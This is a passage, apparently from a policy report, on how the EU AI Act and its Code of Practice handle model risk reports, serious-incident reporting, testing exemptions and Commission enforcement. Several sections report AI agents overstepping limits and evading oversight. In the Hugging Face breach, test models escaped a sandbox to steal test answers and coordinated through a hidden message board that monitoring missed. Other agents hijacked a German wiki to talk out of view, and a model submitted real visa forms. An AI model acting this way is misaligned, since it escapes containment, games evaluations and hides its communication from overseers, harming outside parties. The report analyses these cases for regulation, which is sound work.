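The Framework also contains the company's forecasts of when its models will reach higher tiers. The invented company with a Tier 2 coding model might estimate a 10% chance of reaching Tier 3 by June 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. It has to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind these estimates. The AI Office could then ask whether the Tier 3 safeguards will be ready by June 2027, since the company might need them by then.

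A company has some reason to forecast late dates, because early ones can lead to awkward questions. The Code lets companies draw on surveys and joint forecasts. These can correct one company's optimism, but they could also lead all the companies to make the same mistake. The AI Office can at least compare old forecasts with what happened.

The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

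The company must assess the Framework every 12 months after releasing the model, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate or that it is not following the Framework. It first examines whether the Framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next year. It then lists any occasions when it did not follow the Framework, explains why, and includes a plan to fix any problem that could recur.

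The list of lapses could be very useful to a regulator, but the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment, because the Code expressly requires the company to send only the Framework and its updates.

### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company justifies its decision to go ahead with a particular model and explains how it made that decision. The report must also list conditions under which this justification would fail. These conditions are useful only if they are specific. "Our filters stop fewer than 90% of disguised requests in a monthly test" is much better than "Our safeguards prove inadequate", because nobody could tell when the second condition had been met. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company should update the report.

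The rest of the report supplies the evidence:

- how the company built the model, how people are expected to use it, and which instructions and principles it is meant to follow
- the estimated risks, with a comparison between the safeguarded model and the model at its full ability
- all relevant evaluation results, with the scoring methods and any human baselines
- the safeguards and their limitations
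- available reports from outside evaluators, the reasons for choosing those evaluators, or a justification for using none
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The report also covers discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient model design or reasoning that has become harder for people to read.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can see what the test was like. If the scoring was wrong in half of all cases, five samples would include at least one error about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). If it was wrong in only 5% of cases, the chance would be about 23%, and the office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an error. The office can ask for more samples, but it has to suspect that it needs them.

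The company must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, and can redact only what national security law requires. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must give the company's reasons for proceeding with the model and describe any wider changes in risk, but it can leave out the test results and samples.

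The table shows how the deadlines would work for an invented release.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company notifies the Commission that its planned model will pass the compute threshold |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for approving the Framework |
| 8 March 2027 | Deadline for giving the Framework to the AI Office, if the company approved it on 1 March |
| 1 September 2027 | The company releases the model, and the Model Report is due |
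| 22 September 2027 | Last possible date for the full report with an extension |
| 1 March 2028 | Six-monthly update due, if the report arrived on release day and the model is still among the company's most capable |
| 1 September 2028 | Deadline for the yearly Framework assessment |

The Code sets no waiting period between delivery and release, so millions of people could be using the model before anyone at the AI Office has read the report. A waiting period would give the office a better chance to object, but it would move the system closer to licensing, which the Act does not require for these models.

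The six-monthly update has the exceptions described earlier. Other updates must reach the AI Office within five business days of approval.

Small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can put less detail in their Model Reports if they lack the capacity for more. Less paperwork is reasonable for them, but their models can be just as dangerous as a large company's, and the Code does not let them accept greater risks.

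### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment results. A company does not have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

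A fair criticism of such a summary is that it gives too little detail to check. The company with the coding model could say publicly that its model is in Tier 2 for cyber offence and has strong filters, without disclosing that the model completed 84 of 200 tasks, how the company calculated its error allowance or what score would have put the model in Tier 3. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI's full framework contains the tiers for harmful manipulation that its public summary lacks.

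Martino Lena argues more broadly that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little. One of her examples is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A Model Report must explain the choice of outside evaluators, or why there were none, but the Code does not expressly require a reason for leaving out a particular institute. The public summary need not mention the choice.

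Companies can voluntarily publish more. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. But when disclosure is voluntary, a company can leave out whatever is embarrassing.

The best argument for short summaries is that full reports could help attackers, for example by revealing which requests get past a biological-weapons filter. The AI Office also sees the full version, so the public does not have to do all the checking. But while the office has so few evaluators, outside researchers might notice mistakes that its staff have no time to find. Full publication would not solve everything, since GovAI found that providers have considerable discretion even over what they tell the AI Office about biological risks.

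Companies could publish their tier boundaries, scoring rules, number of tasks and overall results without publishing the tasks. For most tests, this would give an attacker little help. Outsiders could then check the company's arithmetic and notice if it moved a boundary just before a release, though they still could not confirm that it had run the tests properly.

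## What counts as a serious incident

A Model Report deals with harm that a company thinks its model might do, while Article 55(1)(c) applies when something has gone wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must track and document "serious incidents" and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

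Under Article 3(49), something that goes wrong with an AI system is a serious incident if it has one of these results, directly or indirectly:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- the running of critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption
- someone infringes obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm

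The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so one death is enough, although a single death would normally be too small in scale to count as a systemic risk. A provider may therefore have to report incidents unrelated to the systemic risks on its list.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this. "Irreversible" is one example. An attack might shut down a hospital's computers for ten days, after which everything works again. Read literally, the disruption was reversible, so it would not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, however much chaos it caused. The attack would still be a serious incident if a patient died because of delayed treatment.

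"Serious" is just as hard to apply. Losing €50,000 worth of data might ruin a small firm but barely affect a large one. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how to assess seriousness uniformly, since that assessment determines whether anyone has to report the incident.

### From AI systems to models

The definition refers to AI systems, but Article 55 binds the providers of models, and the system often belongs to another company. Commitment 9 of the Code addresses this by covering cases where the "involvement" of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

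For example, if a pharmacy app built on a frontier model recommends a dose that kills a patient, the app is the system that malfunctioned. The model's provider must still report the death if the model's answer contributed to it. The case is less clear if the app's own database contained the wrong dose and the model only repeated it, but "indirectly" is probably broad enough to cover that too.

The provider may not hear about such a case for weeks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents to the signatory or the authorities.

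The Code adds a category, "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself. Article 3(49) of the Act does not list such breaches. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict, so a company could argue that a breach counts only if it also leads to one of the four results listed in the Act. On that reading, the category would only shorten the reporting deadline for some incidents that already had to be reported.

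A signatory would be unwise to rely on this argument. The Code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of limiting systemic risk, and cyber offence is one of the four specified risks. Many breaches would also meet the Act's definition. For instance, a breach that exposes personal data may involve an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

### When the reports are due

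The Code sets a deadline for the first report according to what happened.

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

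The period for reporting starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. The duty to report also applies if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report.

A company has twice as long to report a death as to report a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach may still be spreading and an early warning can help other potential victims.

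The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. It can add the root cause analysis later, along with any related patterns from its monitoring.

The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and limit the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a company could leave one open for a year, though it would have to send the AI Office about 13 updates in that time.

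Suppose that on 10 March 2027 the police tell the invented coding company that criminals used its model to attack hospitals. If the disruption counts as irreversible, the first report is due by 12 March. Otherwise, it is due by 15 March, because the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach. If the company reports on 12 March, its first update is due by 9 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July.

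Signatories can cover similar incidents within the reporting period in one report if they meet the deadlines for the first incident. They must keep their records for at least five years. They should also collect relevant information before an incident occurs, since logs may no longer exist by the time they learn of it.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. A company that expects a report to lead to an investigation has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

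These deadlines are commitments under the Code. Companies that have not signed its Safety and Security chapter, such as Meta, are only required by the Act to report "without undue delay". They would still find it hard to justify taking two months to report an incident that a signatory has to report in five days.

### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow the information listed in Commitment 9. The Commission wanted it to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

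A common format should make it easier to notice when two companies' models fail in the same way. But act legal points out that the template has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one, though a company can add this information itself. A larger limitation is that a template cannot determine whether an event was serious enough to report.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Commitment 9 does not require companies to report near misses separately. They include one in an incident report only if it seems connected to the serious incident. A company may also have to reassess its model after a near miss, so the AI Office may learn of it through an updated Model Report.

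One of Anthropic's tests in 2026 is a borderline case. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

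Nobody suffered any of the harms in Article 3(49), so this was not a serious incident under the EU's definition. It was a near miss only if such harm could realistically have followed, for example if the model had submitted a real person's details and damaged their chance of getting a visa. The episode is informative either way, because the model went from a practice exercise to a live government website without anyone telling it to.

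In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose that reporting depend on how much governments are likely to learn about risk from an event. Reportable events could include unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safeguards. This would bring in many near misses and give the AI Office more to read. For less urgent events, they suggest periodic reports, and they would let companies combine and anonymise some of the information. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a regulator rarely needs to know within five days about an unexpected event that caused no harm.

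### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. These providers must report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened, not to the AI Office. That authority must immediately notify the Commission.

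Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a term for certain breaches of EU law that affect people in several member states. Article 73 has no five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

One event can lead to both kinds of report. If a hospital's emergency triage software runs on a frontier model and a patient dies after the software wrongly puts them at the back of the queue, the software firm would report to the national authority and the model's provider would report to the AI Office. The two companies might report different causes, because the software firm may know only that the model gave a strange answer, while the provider may know only that the model received a badly worded request.

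Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation until it has told the authorities. Commitment 9 has no equivalent rule. A model's provider must investigate the causes of an incident, but it could retrain the model or change its safeguards first, which might make the original behaviour hard to reproduce.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers high-risk systems and presents reporting as an early warning system. The Commission also wants to align this work with the OECD's incident monitor and reporting framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. Because the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

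### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. Arnold and Llerena explain that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

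OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference in August. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that several copies of the models had exchanged results through a message board they had improvised from one of the company's internal tools. OpenAI reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring had missed the coordination, which was discovered only about two months later because of an unrelated outage.

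Hugging Face said the intruder reached a "limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Under the Code, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline. It fits the Act's own definition less easily, because nobody died or was injured and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. The breach would meet that definition more clearly if the datasets contained personal data, or if the repair costs amounted to serious harm to property.

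GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The notification does not prove that OpenAI was required to report, since a company can report an incident voluntarily or as a precaution.

American state law sets a higher threshold for mandatory reporting, and Californian officials said the breach did not meet their state's. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU definition is much broader, particularly because it includes serious harm to property without a minimum sum.

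GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation after an incident. The company whose model caused the harm writes the root cause analysis, so the AI Office has to ask about anything the analysis leaves out.

### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to send each other messages, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways the company did not intend. OpenAI later filed an incident report. The Commission acknowledged the report but did not disclose when it had arrived.

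The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Filling an abandoned website with machine-written messages is hardly serious damage to property, and the case has no obvious connection to health or critical infrastructure. The five-day deadline would apply if the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach. That depends partly on how the agents got control of the site and partly on whether a breach of an unused site can be serious.

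The episode could still matter a great deal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, because agents that find a place to communicate outside their developer's view may later use it for something worse. Article 3(49) measures seriousness by harm that has already happened, so it is poorly suited to identifying this kind of warning.

If the wiki takeover was a serious incident, OpenAI may have reported it late. Reuters found, according to TNW, that the company's leadership had known about the takeover for weeks before it became public. If OpenAI learned of it on 15 August, for example, the five-day deadline would have expired on 20 August and the 15-day deadline on 30 August. Without the actual dates, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether the company reported on time.

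Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. This standard is useful for a report's content but does not clarify which events require a report.

In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, called "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Informal contact may give the office the same facts as a formal report, but the company then has no fixed list of questions to answer and no obvious date for its next update.

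### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Before anyone asks how serious an incident was, there is the question of whether the Act applies to it. The case against applying it to the Hugging Face breach, which Küsters makes for the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities on AI systems and models before they reach the market or go into service.
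2. The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) binds providers only for models that are on the market.
3. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI was testing it internally.
4. OpenAI therefore had no duty under the Act to report the breach.

Küsters says the case "likely" falls outside the reporting rules. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release, when a model's abilities are least familiar.

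Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. His argument is persuasive given the exemption's purpose, which is to protect research, not break-ins at other companies.

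The Act's wording gives this reply less support. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. That describes a planned trial, whereas OpenAI had planned a test with no access to the outside world. The reply also answers only the first premise. Even if Article 2(8) did not exempt the escape, the unreleased model would still not have been on the market.

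The third premise leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part in the attack alongside the unreleased one. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI already had to report serious incidents involving it. This duty would probably apply even if OpenAI was testing a special version without the usual filters that it had never offered to the public, because the Code generally treats different versions as the same model, including those with few or no safeguards.

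A better objection is that Sol may have mattered less to the breach than the other model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, which found that an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role". But the duty covers indirect involvement, so Sol need not have been the main contributor. This reply would fail if Sol contributed nothing that affected the outcome.

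A model can be on the market in the legal sense without a public release. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's guidelines also count some internal use as being on the market. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, purely internal use stays outside the rules if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect anyone's rights.

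If OpenAI used its research model to write the software behind ChatGPT, for instance, it might have placed that model on the market without selling access to it. The case for market placement is much weaker if OpenAI only tested the model. The Commission told MLex that internal use such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic might count as market placement, and that it would assess each incident separately. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

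Signatories to the Code promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before a model reaches the market. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. OpenAI signed the Code in full, so on an ordinary reading its promise covers incidents during testing.

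This is the clearest of the replies, but its legal force is limited because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts. A company that broke its promise would lose credibility with the AI Office, but it would not necessarily have breached Article 55. A company may also not know in time whether it has to report. If an incident occurs while it is testing a model in July, it may not decide until October whether to release the model. If it releases the model, the incident was part of the lifecycle of a model on the market, and the reporting deadline passed months earlier. If it abandons the model, it may never have had a duty to report. The only safe course for a signatory is therefore to report straight away.

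### Lawfare and cep

Unlike Küsters, the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Their article appeared in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

The disagreement is narrow and depends on which models were involved. Küsters describes the case as involving an unreleased model, and on those facts his reading of the Act is plausible. But OpenAI's own account also included Sol, which makes the Lawfare conclusion more convincing for this breach. If the same thing happened with only an unreleased model that the company used solely for tests, cep's argument would be stronger, and the public would depend on the company to disclose the incident voluntarily.

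It is therefore odd for the duty to depend on whether a released model was involved. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whichever of OpenAI's models carried out most of it. The rule might also give companies a small incentive to keep released models out of their riskiest tests, which would make the results harder to compare without making anyone safer.

It is also unclear whether the agents in the wiki case ran on a released model. According to TNW, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has addressed this publicly. OpenAI's decision to file a report is therefore weak evidence about what the law requires.

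### What lawmakers propose

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the testing exemption. He told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption covers models that escape from tests, he thinks the EU should update the Act. In his view, the risk begins when the technology becomes available, not when a company launches it.

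Küsters also wants clarification, which he says could come through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and ordinary flights. The comparison suits incidents that harm outsiders, because people would expect investigators to examine a crash into a house even if the aircraft was not yet on sale.

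In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive and the case for a new European approach to liability. Recent incidents have widened that debate to include harm during testing. Liability rules could help a victim such as Hugging Face recover its costs, and would give companies a financial reason to secure their tests. The AI Office would still need another way to learn that something had gone wrong.

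Two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter calling for full enforcement of the existing rules. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the letter also calls on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their own models. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU.

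Guidance would be the quickest of these remedies. The Commission could state that it expects a report whenever a model under test affects systems or people outside the company, even if the company has not released the model. Most signatories would probably comply, since their promise under the Code already suggests they should. But guidance cannot override Article 2(8), and a company that refused could ask the Court of Justice to apply the exemption as written. Only an amendment to the Act would remove that defence for a model that has never been on the market.

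## How the Commission and the AI Office supervise providers

Providers decide what to write in their incident reports, Frameworks and Model Reports. The Commission can check these documents using its powers under Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act. Article 88 gives it sole authority over the duties of GPAI providers, and the AI Office does the work. National authorities cannot use these powers themselves, but they can ask the Commission to use them when they need help with a case.

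| Step | When the Commission can take it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Clarification and voluntary changes |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance, or when the scientific panel makes a well-founded request | Documents and answers |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert | Test results from the Commission or its experts |
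| Requested measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Compliance, new safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, ignores a request or measure, or refuses access | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the three middle powers as designed to escalate. The Commission can still skip steps. After a qualified alert, it could evaluate a model without first sending a questionnaire, and it could fine a company that never published a training summary without evaluating its model.

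### Two kinds of dialogue

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the AI Office assesses how a provider handles systemic risk and answers the provider's questions about the rules. They began after the duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission expected to continue them after August 2026, perhaps more intensively, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

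Until then, the office could do little if a company would not talk to it. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). They were also reluctant to share the summary of training data, which was already mandatory.

The AI Office can open a more formal "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

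For example, a company might promise to keep its most capable model off the open internet during hacking tests. The Commission would get a safeguard within weeks instead of arguing for years over whether the company had broken the law, and the company would avoid a finding against it. The promise would have to be specific enough to check, because a vague one such as "We will improve our containment" would be nearly worthless even if the Commission made it binding.

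### Requests for information

Article 91, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

This power fills some of the gaps in the Code's reporting rules. A Model Report has to include only five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but the AI Office could ask the invented coding company for the results of all 200 hacking tasks. It could also ask for the yearly Framework assessment, including its list of lapses.

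Mätzler reports that the office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same phrase for requests that a company may decline to answer, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar process for AI developers, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and a fine becomes possible after that. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request, so the second request may be more a matter of practice than a legal requirement.

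### Access to the model

A provider's written answers can be complete but still wrong about what its model can do, so Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, test the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for access to models. The Commission must issue a decision specifying what access it wants, under which conditions and by when. It can ask for access to the programming interface, the source code, the weights or the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access can include everything the provider's own employees have, much as in embedded evaluation, but here the provider cannot decline.

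The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. A limit of 50 questions an hour might do that, so the Commission can set minimum speeds. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's tests. Otherwise, the provider could see which dangerous tasks the evaluators were trying and prepare its answers, or even retrain the model.

When it appoints experts, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably unavoidable when so few people can test a frontier model. The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if there are serious doubts about the expert's independence.

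Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since August, the AI Office no longer has to depend on such offers for models the Act covers.

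### Measures, up to recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it put safeguards in place if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The coding company's model scored 42% on the company's own test, or 58% with the error allowance. If the AI Office's experts used better tools and the same model scored 85%, the company's Tier 2 safeguards would look inadequate by its own standards, since Tier 3 begins at 80%. The Commission could then require stronger safeguards or take the hacking functions off the market until those safeguards were in place.

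On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised recall in connection with specific incidents.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and the Commission must have a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act, which is an initial finding based on the evidence so far, without a full investigation. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The 2024 text of Articles 91 to 93 does not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission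 has used procedural rules to give itself a power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only covers urgent cases.

### Fines

The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a worldwide turnover below €500 million, because it exceeds 3% of their turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. Christoph estimates the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The corresponding limits are 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the GDPR. However, national authorities enforce most of the GDPR, and they have done so unevenly.

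Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore an information request or refuse access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 as adopted puts those failures under the same 3% limit. The lower figures resemble those in Article 99 for giving national authorities false information. The difference matters because a company with something serious to hide might refuse access if the maximum fine for refusing were a third of the maximum for the infringement.

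### The provider's rights

Article 94 also gives providers procedural rights against the Commission, taken from the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that regulation, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before ordering a measure, but in urgent cases it can act before hearing from the company.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can extend the deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, except for other parties' business secrets. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the whole file without redactions, but they cannot show it to their client, which is a sensible restriction when the file contains a rival's test results.

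A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission must act within five years of the conduct in question, or of its end if it continued or recurred. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If a company hid a failed safety test on 1 March 2027 and the Commission requested information about it on 1 February 2030, the period would run until early 2035.

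### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of sixty independent experts. They have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

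The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must set out the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model, request measures or designate the model as carrying systemic risk, but does not have to do any of these. The second ground for an alert could be useful for models that the compute threshold misses.

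The experts may need confidential information to justify an alert. One third of the members, or 20 if all 60 seats are filled, can authorise a rapporteur to ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission can refuse, so the panel may be unable to confirm a suspected problem without help from the office it is supposed to alert.

Another possible weakness is that some panel members helped write the Code. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who led work on its Safety and Security chapter, are both on the panel, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call. The two men know the Code very well, but they may be slower to notice flaws in it.

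On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert.

### Do signatories get easier treatment?

The AI Office has the same powers over a company whether or not it signs the Code, but signing affects how the Office supervises it. A company that does not sign can expect more questions about its methods. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take account of commitments made under the Code.

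Christoph argues that the AI Office should make this difference visible to give companies such as Meta a clear reason to sign. But signatories develop many of the most capable models, so a regulator that scrutinised them less closely could miss serious problems. The promised leniency for signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments covered only the first year, which ended just as the Commission's power to fine began.

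The first requests suggest that the Commission gave at least as much weight to a provider's openness as to whether it had signed the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both later faced questions, although they had signed the Code in full.

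### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Commission opened three reporting channels around the start of enforcement, which differ in who can use them and what users can report (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

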